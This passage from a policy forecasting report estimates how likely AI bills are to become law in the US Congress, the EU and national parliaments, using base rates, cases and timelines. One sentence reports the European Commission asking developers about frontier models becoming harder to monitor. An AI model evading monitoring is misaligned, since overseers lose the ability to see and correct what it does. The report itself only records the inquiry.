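It is hard to tell from one case which of these advantages mattered most, but events in 2026 offer a partial test. Klobuchar and Cruz were again working on an AI bill, this time a broader one on AI innovation and accountability. They were joined by Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who largely controls what the Senate votes on. Thune told reporters in September, "we'll see if, with everything going on right now … if it gets any traction," Roll Call reported. Influential sponsors from both parties were not enough to move the broader bill quickly. A forecaster should therefore treat the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a precedent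 for narrow bills on deepfakes or children's safety, and give it little weight for frontier safety bills.

### A tested model of congressional passage

Nay built a model to predict which bills in Congress would become law and tested it on the 68,863 bills from 2001 to 2015. As in real forecasting, the model predicted the outcome of every bill in each Congress after learning only from earlier Congresses. The test Eidelman and colleagues used for state bills is less strict because it normally mixes bills from different years.

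The model used both a bill's text and its context. For the text, Nay trained one language model on enacted bills and another on failed ones, then used them to score whether each sentence was more like those in enacted or failed bills. The context included the sponsor's party, seniority and committee positions, the number of cosponsors, and the bill's subject, length and month of introduction. Several statistical models, mostly based on decision trees, then used the sentence scores and context to estimate the bill's probability of enactment.

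Accuracy is a poor measure here, because predicting that every bill will fail is right 96% of the time. Nay instead reports the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen enacted bill above a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information used | AUC at introduction | AUC with latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Past pass rate of the bill's chamber | 0.58 | 0.58 |
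| Text only | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Context only | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.96 |

When a bill is introduced, its sponsor is a better guide to its outcome than its text, as Eidelman and colleagues also found for state bills. Having a sponsor in the majority party raised the predicted probability of success considerably, and having a longer-serving sponsor also raised it.

The 0.96 figure overstates how well the model performs on newly filed bills, for which the fair figure is 0.85. For 87% of the bills, the latest version was the one first introduced, because they never advanced. A new version usually exists only because a committee or chamber has acted, so the model could use the revised text as a sign that a bill was already advancing.

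A good ranking also leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one bill. The log-loss fell from 0.157 for the simple pass rate to 0.122 for the full model at introduction and 0.083 with the latest version of each bill. This means the geometric average of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes rose from about 85% to 89% and then 92%. The 85% is high mostly because nearly all bills fail.

Nay's model gave the bill that became the Affordable Care Act a 23% chance of becoming law when its text was still about housing taxes, and 60% on its later text. Both were far above the 5% baseline, but the first forecast had nothing to do with health insurance. Any model that follows bill numbers has this limit, because a bill can keep its number when its subject changes. Nay's data also ends in 2015, and the share of bills becoming law has since fallen by more than half. Someone using the findings today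 should keep the ranking factors but replace the old 4% average with 1% to 2%.

### Attempts to block state AI laws

A proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws is itself a bill or provision with a low starting rate, so the same method applies. The attempts since 2025 have used different vehicles and offered different things in return:

| Attempt | Vehicle | Federal duties offered | Outcome by early December 2026 |
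|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Budget bill | None comparable to the state laws | Senate removed it |
| Late 2025 proposal | NDAA for fiscal 2026 | No agreed standard | Left out of the final act |
| Obernolte–Trahan proposal, 2026 | Standalone House bill | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Not enacted |
| Senate negotiators' draft, 2026 | Draft bill | Duty of care, federal power to block models | Not enacted |

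The 2025 moratorium on enforcing state AI laws came closest to becoming law. The House passed it as part of a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. Provisions in such bills must concern the budget, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The rest of the bill became law three days later.

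House Republican leaders then explored adding preemption to the NDAA, but the final version in December 2025 left it out. President Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws that month.

The 2026 proposals combined preemption of state AI laws with federal rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

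On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would set national standards to avoid differing state rules. The June draft and the July bill share their main sponsors and much of their purpose, so they are best counted as one attempt.

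In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft may have been a version of the bill by Thune and Klobuchar, who had not yet released its text.

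These proposals faced opposition from both parties. Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies and called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that companies could regulate themselves. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution likely to reach a vote. Adding federal duties to a preemption bill can win Democratic votes but lose Republican ones, and removing them can have the opposite effect.

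No preemption statute had passed by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published on December 7, Smith (2026) still treats a federal standard as something the next Congress might pass. The defense bill is the main remaining bill that could carry preemption in this Congress. The December 8 text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has nine divisions, including one on water projects and one on forests, but none devoted to AI. A short preemption clause could still fit under "Other Matters", and forecasters with open questions can search the final text for one.

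Preemption has an estimated 2% chance of becoming law before this Congress ends and an estimated 10% to 15% chance in the next. The estimate for the next Congress is many times the rate for an ordinary bill, because party leaders and the White House want some form of preemption and have several large bills to attach it to. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party is doing on AI. But any agreement would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. These estimates are judgments, because two clear defeats and two unfinished attempts are too few to calculate a rate from.

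If enacted, a 2026 proposal like the FRONTIER Act would create federal safety duties and could override similar state duties on the same day. These two events are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would not give the probability that both happen.

### What happens on January 3, 2027

The 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not passed both chambers lapses. To revive a bill in the 120th Congress, a sponsor has to file it again under a new number, and it goes back to committee even if one chamber had already passed it. If both chambers passed a bill in time, the president can still sign it shortly afterwards.

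The Senate passed an earlier version of the TAKE IT DOWN Act in December 2024, but the House did not take it up, and it lapsed a month later. Its sponsors refiled it in January 2025, and it became law that May. Thune and Klobuchar got an AI accountability bill through committee in the 118th Congress, but it also lapsed, and nearly two years later they were still negotiating its successor.

A bill still pending in December can become law. With two weeks left in the 118th Congress, 137 of its bills had become law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive in the modern era*. That was exactly half the final total. Contested bills can also pass this late. Trump signed a sweeping overhaul of environmental permitting on December 3, 2026, over the objections of many Democrats, according to News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal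 environmental reviews* (2026).

Laws enacted late in a Congress are mostly bills that had already passed at least one chamber, or text that leaders added to a larger package. An AI bill still in committee in the final December has almost no chance of passing alone. Its forecast should fall well below 1%, which covers the chance that someone attaches its text to the defense bill or a spending bill. The bill expires when the Congress ends on January 3, so its forecast becomes zero. The forecast for the same proposal in the next Congress returns to the ordinary starting rate, adjusted for the new majority and for how far the old version got.

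## AI proposals in the European Union

About 90% of the European Commission's legislative proposals become law, compared with about 12% of AI bills in US states and 2% in Congress. Of three prominent AI proposals since 2021, the EU adopted two and the Commission withdrew one. A reasonable starting estimate is that a new AI proposal has an 85% chance of becoming law. Most of the uncertainty is about what duties it will impose and when they will apply.

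### How often proposals become law

Most EU laws need the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, under the *ordinary legislative procedure*. *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026) counts the files in this procedure from July 1999 to August 2024. Parliament and the Council adopted 2,201, 260 were withdrawn or rejected, and 121 were still pending. Of the files that reached an outcome, 89% became law (2,201 of 2,461). Even if every pending file later failed, the rate would be 85%.

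The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* gives similar figures for the five-year term that ended in July 2024. Parliament and the Council adopted 415 files and the Commission withdrew 43, so 91% of these 458 files became law. The Commission tabled 468 proposals during the term, but dividing 415 by 468 does not give a pass rate, because some of the adopted files were proposed before the term and some of the 468 proposals were still pending when it ended.

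A third count covers withdrawn proposals. *Responsive Withdrawal?* (Reh, Bressanelli and Koop, 2020) followed 1,288 files from 2006 to 2018 and found 151 announcements that the Commission would withdraw a proposal. Two files appeared more than once, and the Commission never carried out eight of the withdrawals, which leaves about 141 withdrawn files, or 11%. The three counts overlap in time, so they are not independent, but they leave little doubt that the adoption rate is close to 90%.

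### Why so few proposals fail

The Commission screens its ideas before they become proposals, partly by consulting governments and companies. It can also often judge what Parliament and the Council will accept, as the JCMS blog's *European Commission's Agenda-setting Influence* explains, and it writes proposals likely to succeed. The Commission tabled 468 proposals on all subjects in five years, while US state legislators filed more than twice as many bills on AI alone in 2025.

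Many ideas therefore fail before they become proposals, and the 89% rate excludes them. A forecast made before the Commission proposes a law also has to include the chance that it will do so. If that chance is 30%, the chance that the law will pass is about 0.30 × 0.89, or 27%.

EU proposals do not expire automatically. After the 2019 European election, the new Parliament inherited 130 unfinished proposals. It chose to continue with 120 and asked the Commission to withdraw ten. The Commission had withdrawn eight by mid-2024 and put the other two on its 2025 withdrawal list. A proposal can therefore remain pending for years before it wins a majority. Governments in the Council blocked a directive on women on company boards for ten years before it became law in the 2019–2024 term.

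### When the Commission withdraws a proposal

The Commission publishes a list of intended withdrawals with its annual work programme. In the data from Reh and colleagues, a pending file had a 4.1% chance of appearing on the list in any one year. The risk varied a good deal:

- In the first or last year of a Commission's term, the odds of an announcement were nearly five times as high as in other years.
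- Each additional year that a file was pending multiplied the odds by about 1.8.
- Complex files and files that attracted heavy press coverage were less likely to appear.

If two in every five years are first or last years, and nothing else differs, the 4.1% average corresponds to about 2% in the middle years and 8% in the first and last years. A European election does not end a proposal, but the new Commission is more likely to withdraw it.

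For a forecaster working today, national elections are a weaker guide to withdrawals than the Commission's own calendar. Boranbay-Akan, König and Osnabrügge (2017), in *The imperfect agenda-setter*, studied proposals from November 1993 to December 2009 and concluded that electoral and procedural uncertainty both helped explain withdrawals. They argued that elections matter because the Commission cannot be sure whose vote will be decisive by the time Parliament and the Council act. Reh and colleagues tested national elections on later data and found no significant effect. This does not refute the earlier result, because the two studies measure elections differently, and one covers actual withdrawals while the other covers announcements.

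Support from national leaders is a good sign that a proposal won't be withdrawn. Bressanelli and colleagues recorded which proposals the European Council, where heads of state or government meet, had named as priorities in its summit conclusions. Of these, 305 had become law or were still pending, and the Commission had withdrawn only three. This is probably partly because leaders name proposals that are already likely to pass.

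Withdrawals may have become more common. The European Commission listed 37 proposals for withdrawal in February 2025, and its *Commission work programme 2026* lists another 25. It formally withdrew 32 proposals in 2025, 21 of them in the ordinary legislative procedure. The earlier data averaged about 13 withdrawal announcements a year. But 2025 was a new Commission's first full year, when a long list is normal.

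### How long adoption takes

| Files | Average time from proposal to signature |
|---|---|
| All adopted, 1999–2024 | 21 months |
| All adopted, 2019–2024 | 20 months |
| Same, without urgent procedures | 24 months |
| Urgent procedures | 1.7 months |
| First-reading agreements | 17 months |
| Early second-reading agreements | 39 months |

The first row comes from Bressanelli and colleagues and the rest from Parliament's report. Parliament and the Council reach a first-reading agreement before Parliament has fixed its formal position. These agreements made up 86% of the files adopted in the 2019–2024 term and 89% in the previous term, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025).

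The best starting estimate for a non-emergency proposal is 24 months, though 10% of adopted files took more than three years. The 39-month average is a poor guide for an AI proposal because almost all the files in it were budget programmes that the 2019 election interrupted.

### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. Negotiators from the two institutions, with the Commission present, then met in five *trilogues* and reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament and the Council signed the act on June 13, 2024, and it entered into force on August 1.

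The process took almost 38 months, which puts the act among the slowest tenth of adopted files. More than two years passed before the trilogues began. Once Parliament and the Council both had positions, they took six months to reach a deal and another six to complete the formal steps. For a similar file, a forecaster can therefore wait until both positions exist before narrowing the range of dates.

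The text also changed a great deal:

| Subject | Proposal, 2021 | Final act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | No specific duties | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| The most capable of these models | No specific duties | Also evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Banned practices | Four | Eight |
| Highest fine | €30 million or 6% of global turnover | €35 million or 7% |
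| Fine for most other breaches | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Systems on the high-risk list | All covered | Exemption for some that pose no significant risk |
| Impact assessment on fundamental rights | None | Required of certain deployers |

The duties for general-purpose models matter most for AI safety. These models can perform many tasks, and companies build other products on them. The 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use, such as sorting job applications, so it largely did not cover models with no fixed use. The Council added rules for general-purpose systems to its version. Parliament added duties for the models themselves after ChatGPT, released in November 2022, drew attention to them. The final act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

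In 2021, someone could have correctly forecast that the AI Act would pass, yet probably have concluded from the proposal that it would not bind the developers of large language models. The EU added a whole category of duties after the proposal, which is a bigger change than the weakening common in US states.

How much a text changes also depends on which department of the Commission wrote it. *One agenda-setter or many?* (Rauh) compared 2,237 proposals from 1994 to 2016 with the resulting laws to measure how much the text had been edited. Some departments were better than others at anticipating what Parliament and the Council would accept. A forecaster could check how much earlier proposals from the same department changed before becoming law.

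### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that also simplified other parts of the act.

Parliament and the Council had until August 2 to adopt this proposal before the original duties began. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records that talks failed on April 29, 2026, and that negotiators reached a deal on May 7 after a nine-hour session. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the EU published the law on July 24 as Regulation 2026/1744 and that it entered into force on July 27. That was six days before the deadline and about eight months after the proposal.

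The law delayed the duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, and by 12 months, to August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Council of the EU's announcement of the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes this timetable as fixed. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, with the same two dates as the latest possible.

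Parliament and the Council also added bans to a law meant to lighten the rules. From December 2, 2026, the AI Act prohibits AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies must also mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. For generators on the market before August 2, 2026, this duty applies from December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Commission had proposed giving them until February 2027. The law also loosened the rules for AI in machinery, which no longer has to meet both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules.

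Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias and gives a larger role to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the act.

Once the Commission had proposed the delay, one could forecast fairly safely that it would become law, but much less safely that it would do so in time. On April 30, when the first talks had just failed and three months were left, a forecaster could reasonably have given a 95% chance to eventual adoption and perhaps 80% to adoption before August 2. The start date of every high-risk duty depended on whether the delay was adopted in time.

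### What authorities can enforce in December 2026

| Duty | Start date | In effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Yes |
| General-purpose model duties | August 2, 2025 | Yes, with fines since August 2, 2026 |
| Transparency duties, such as labeling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks from older generators | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
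| Bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 | No |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | No |

The order of enforcement is nearly the reverse of what the 2021 proposal implied. The high-risk duties, which were the core of the proposal, will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Regulators can already enforce the duties on general-purpose models, which were not in the proposal, although the 2024 text gave providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025.

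The Commission itself enforces the duties on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its capacity is modest, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

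The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

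The Commission does not seem to have gone beyond such requests. Uuk also reports an open letter to the European Council from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and others. The signatories urge EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with the Commission's requests followed by evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They would have had less reason to ask if those steps were under way. This evidence is indirect, so the Commission's own announcements would be a better source for resolving a question about a first fine or formal case.

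The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives a rough idea of how long a first fine might take. The Commission enforces that law against the largest platforms, whose duties began in August 2023. It issued its first fine, against X, in December 2025, more than two years later. A similar interval would put the first fine on a general-purpose model provider in late 2028. One precedent is weak evidence, and a serious incident could lead to an earlier fine, but a fine within months of a first request for information is unlikely.

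National authorities have most of the responsibility for high-risk systems, and many governments were late in setting them up. Each member state was supposed to name a single point of contact by August 2, 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had one, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that cites a European Parliament briefing. More have probably done so since. When a duty depends on national authorities, a forecaster should check the country concerned, because some states may still lack an enforcer after the duty has begun across the EU.

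### The directive that failed

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission listed the directive for withdrawal on February 11, 2025, approved the withdrawal on July 16 and published it on October 6. The Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) gives all three dates.

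The Commission gave "No foreseeable agreement" as its reason for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called the decision a surprise. The directive was newer than most of the proposals withdrawn with it. In the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), 24 of the 32 entries date from 2021 or earlier.

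A forecaster who in 2022 gave the directive a 90% chance of becoming law may have made a sound estimate, even though the directive was later withdrawn. If three proposals each have a 90% chance, at least one will fail 27% of the time. One withdrawal among three AI proposals is therefore no reason to think that AI proposals fail more often than others.

The more serious mistake would have been to keep the estimate at 90% until February 2025. By then, several signs had turned against the directive:

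- After more than two years, neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position on it. The AI Act had positions from both after 26 months.
- A new Commission had taken office in December 2024 and was about to publish its first work programme.
- A related law had passed. The revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed on the same day, already covered harm from defective software.

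Judging by the odds that Reh and colleagues found, the first two signs raised the directive's chance of appearing on the next withdrawal list to perhaps 10% to 15%, compared with the usual 4%. Withdrawal was still unlikely that year. The chance that the directive would eventually become law had fallen by more, because it could also fail in any later year.

A file's chance of becoming law can be estimated from its age alone. About 220 of the 2,201 adopted files took more than three years. If half of the 260 failed files also lasted that long, a file still pending after three years had a 220 ÷ (220 + 130), or 63%, chance of becoming law. If all of them did, the chance was 46%. These estimates don't account for how far a file has progressed, which matters more than its age. By April 2024, three years after the AI Act was proposed, Parliament had already voted for the agreed text, so adoption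 was almost certain.

A provisional agreement between negotiators is the strongest sign that a proposal will become law. Parliament and the Council adopted roughly 300 files through trilogues in the 2019–2024 term. Parliament's report lists six agreements that later ran into trouble in the Council. Five became law after further negotiation, and one, on social security, is still unfinished after governments rejected two deals. Trouble at this stage can also change the content of a law that passes. Parliament had to agree to cover fewer companies to get the votes for a directive on companies' responsibility for their supply chains.

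| Latest event | Chance of becoming law | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the law | 89% | Measured, 1999–2024 |
| Three years pass with no deal | 45% to 65% | Estimated from the ages of adopted files |
| Negotiators reach a provisional agreement | About 98% | Estimated from the 2019–2024 term |
| Commission lists the proposal for withdrawal | 5% or less | Estimated from withdrawals carried out |

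The last row allows for proposals that are not withdrawn but still never pass. From 2006 to 2018, the Commission carried out about 95% of its announced withdrawals. In 2025, it listed 37 proposals for withdrawal and formally withdrew 32, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially withdraws 32 legislative proposals* (2025), so a few more than usual may have avoided withdrawal.

If a new AI proposal would add duties for companies, 85% is a better starting estimate than 89%, because the current Commission is trying to reduce such duties. The Commission says that 25 of the 47 legislative initiatives in its 2026 programme have a significant element of simplification. A proposal that would lighten existing duties, as the Omnibus did, could start at 90% or slightly higher. Both adjustments are judgments, and they are small compared with the uncertainty about timing.

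When the Commission gave up on the liability directive, it said it would consider whether to propose something else. Suppose there is a 20% chance, a figure invented for this example, that it will propose a new AI liability law by the end of 2027. If the proposal has an 85% chance of eventually passing, and a 70% chance of doing so by the end of 2029 if it does pass, the chance that the EU will adopt the law by then is 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 12%. Most of the doubt is about whether the Commission will propose a law, which the EU's 89% adoption rate does not cover.

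## AI bills in other national parliaments

In most national parliaments, who introduced an AI bill is the best predictor of whether it will pass. In parliamentary systems, about 80% of government bills pass, compared with fewer than 20% of bills from individual members (only about 4% in Britain). Since 2021, at least five general AI bills from governments have either passed or failed, and four became law. Most of the four put few enforceable duties on AI companies.

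### Government bills and members' bills

The gap between the two kinds of sponsor exists in presidential systems too, though it is smaller there. Saiegh (2014), in *Lawmaking*, gives typical figures for democracies:

| System | Sponsor | Share of bills introduced | Share that become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | Government | At least 70% | About 80% |
| Parliamentary | Individual legislators | 27% | Under 20% |
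| Presidential | Executive | Just over 25% | About 65% |
| Presidential | Individual legislators | Over 72% | 20% |

Rates also differ a great deal between countries. Saiegh, in *Political Prowess or "Lady Luck"?*, measured how often lower houses approved the proposals of presidents and prime ministers in 39 countries from 1946 to 2000. The average was 74%. The study's regression gives each country a coefficient, *a*, for the log-odds of approval when the leader's party holds its usual share of seats. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−a) turns that coefficient into a rate:

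| Country | Coefficient | Implied approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.551 | 97% |
| Canada | 2.678 | 94% |
| Italy | 1.454 | 81% |
| Japan | 1.388 | 80% |
| South Korea | 1.227 | 77% |
| Brazil | 0.200 | 55% |

These rates are old, and they slightly overstate the chance that a bill becomes law because they leave out upper houses. Brazil's rate is also imprecise, since anything from 48% to 61% would fit the data.

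Governments without a majority still win approval for most of their proposals. Leaders whose party held about 60% of the seats won approval for 85% of their proposals, and those with about 45% won 75%. Saiegh argues that governments lose votes mainly because they can't predict how legislators will respond to pressure from voters, donors and party leaders. To test this, the study simulated 5,000 votes in a 100-member legislature where every member voted by coin toss, and counted how often most of the leader's party ended up on the winning side. With 45 seats, this happened 74% of the time, almost exactly the real average.

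That match holds only for averages. Presidents of Brazil and Ecuador passed less than 30% of their proposals, while leaders in Belgium and West Germany passed more than two-thirds with about the same share of seats. A forecaster should therefore start from the country's own rate and adjust it slightly for seat share.

In Britain, backbenchers and peers introduced 2,516 private members' bills between 2010 and 2024, of which 110 (4.4%) became law, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. These bills usually get only 13 Fridays a session. Opponents can talk until time runs out, because speeches have no time limit and a vote to end the debate needs 100 supporters. If a bill requires new spending, ministers can stop it by declining to move the necessary resolution.

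The 4.4% success rate varies widely by type of bill. A lottery at the start of each session gives 20 members of the House of Commons the chance to introduce a bill with priority for debating time, and those members sponsored three-quarters of the 110 bills that became law. Eleven full sessions would have produced about 220 such bills, so roughly 38% of them became law, compared with about 1% of the rest. Some of the successful bills were government measures that departments had drafted and given to a willing backbencher. More than half of the bills that passed second reading and got a committee date became law, so reaching that stage justifies a much higher forecast.

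Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill is in one of the groups least likely to become law, bills that begin in the House of Lords. Only five of those became law in the 14 years. The bill would have created an AI regulator, and the Lords passed it in May 2024, but Parliament dissolved for an election before the Commons could consider it. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, and it has not become law. Such a bill can still prompt ministers to act. In 2018, one member blocked a backbench bill against taking photographs up people's clothing, and the government then introduced its own.

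### Four AI laws that passed

| Country | Final vote | In force | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | December 26, 2024 | January 22, 2026 | Transparency, frontier safety and high-impact duties, with small fines |
| Japan | May 28, 2025 | September 1, 2025 (in full) | Government planning and a duty to cooperate, without fines |
| Italy | September 17, 2025 | October 10, 2025 | A deepfake crime and some disclosure duties |
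| Vietnam | December 10, 2025 | March 1, 2026 | Duties that increase with a system's risk |

South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closest to the American frontier safety laws. According to Eichen's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, companies must be open about generative and high-impact AI, meet safety requirements for frontier models, and follow broader rules for managing high-impact systems in sensitive fields. The safety requirements apply to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53, so they cover very few systems.

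South Korea's penalties are light. A company that fails to label AI-generated content can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*, while California can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a company can also be fined for refusing an inspection, disobeying a corrective order or failing to appoint a required domestic representative. The representative requirement applies to foreign companies with at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea.

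The US International Trade Administration reports that the science ministry will defer even these fines, along with investigations, for at least a year, except in exceptional cases. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the grace period "multi-year" and quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The other accounts support only a one-year minimum, which ends on January 22, 2027. The forecast probability of a first fine before that date should be close to zero, and the probability for later in 2027 depends mostly on whether the ministry extends the period. The ministry has reasons to extend it, because the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* found that many implementation problems remained after nearly 13 months of preparation.

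South Korea's success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into one law, so the rate is 5% if each bill counts separately (1 in 19) and 100% if they count as one proposal. An earlier AI bill cleared a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when that Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Counting it as a second proposal lowers the 100% rate to 50%.

**Japan's** government submitted its AI bill on February 28, 2025, and both houses passed it within three months, even though the ruling coalition had lost its majority in the lower house. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the act requires a national AI plan and sets up a headquarters under the prime minister. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give guidance. But the act contains no fines, and a company that ignores it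 faces no legal consequences except under other laws, so the duty is not binding in the sense used in this report.

**Italy's** Law 132/2025 took longer to pass, about 16 months from its introduction in the Senate, partly because the Chamber of Deputies changed the text and sent it back. Anyone who spreads an AI-made or altered image, video or voice without the person's consent, and causes unjust harm, can go to prison for one to five years. Employers must tell workers when they use AI, and professionals must tell clients. Most of the duties on developers in Italy still come from the EU AI Act.

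**Vietnam's** National Assembly passed its AI law within about two months of receiving it. The law sorts systems into risk levels, sets the strictest rules for high-risk ones and requires labels on some AI-generated content. Companies with systems already in use have until March 1, 2027 to comply, or until September 1, 2027 in health care, education and finance. The Communist Party controls the assembly, which almost never rejects a government bill, so the law's quick passage is weak evidence of what a parliament with competing parties would do.

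### Canada's bill and the calendar

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act on June 16, 2022, as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks, keep records and report serious harm. Companies that breached these duties would have faced fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. For some related crimes, the maximum would have been C$25 million or 5%, again whichever was greater.

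Bill C-27 passed second reading in April 2023 and went to a House of Commons committee. That autumn, after critics complained that the bill left too much to later regulations, the government proposed extensive changes. The bill was still in committee on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed pending government bills. Private members' bills in the House survive prorogation, though. The House could have revived C-27 in a new session, but an election followed, and the new government did not bring back the bill's AI act in its old form.

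In June 2022, a forecast of about 90% for the Canadian bill would have been defensible, because Canada's historical rate is 94% and the minority Liberal government had an agreement with a smaller party that kept it in office. By October 2024, that forecast would have been far too high, because the smaller party had ended the agreement, an election was due within a year, and the bill had not finished its first committee stage.

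At that point the forecast depends on whether the government will last:

P(law) = P(government lasts long enough) × P(bill passes | government lasts)

If the remaining stages needed nine months and the government had a 40% chance of surviving that long, a bill with a 90% chance of passing given enough time would have a 36% chance overall (0.40 × 0.90). The 40% is invented, but almost any reasonable figure would have put the forecast well below the historical rate.

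Some bills pass despite political turmoil. South Korea's Assembly passed its AI act 12 days after impeaching the president and 11 days before Canada's bill died. The act had been through committee and needed only one more vote in a single chamber. Both sides also supported it, following what MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026) describes as an agreement between the ruling and opposition parties. When a government looks likely to fall, a forecaster should count the stages left and ask whether the opposition would pass the bill anyway.

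### Brazil's stalled bill

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 shows that a popular bill can take a long time to become law. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) lists Senator Rodrigo Pacheco as the author, which formally makes it a member's bill, but he was then the Senate's president. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes a risk-based text with duties on transparency, governance and human oversight. The Senate's version allows fines of up to 50 million reais per violation.

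The Senate approved it unanimously on December 10, 2024, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies the following March. Since then, the Chamber has missed one target after another:

- The special committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had said the committee would vote in 2025, but it ended the year without doing so, as Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) reported.
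- Ribeiro and the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, then agreed on a committee report by May 19, 2026 and a floor vote on May 27. Neither happened.
- On June 9, Motta put off the vote until the Chamber could reach an understanding with the Senate, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*.
- By August 21, the bill still had no report and no date. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), from a Brazilian law firm, blames political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the year's elections.

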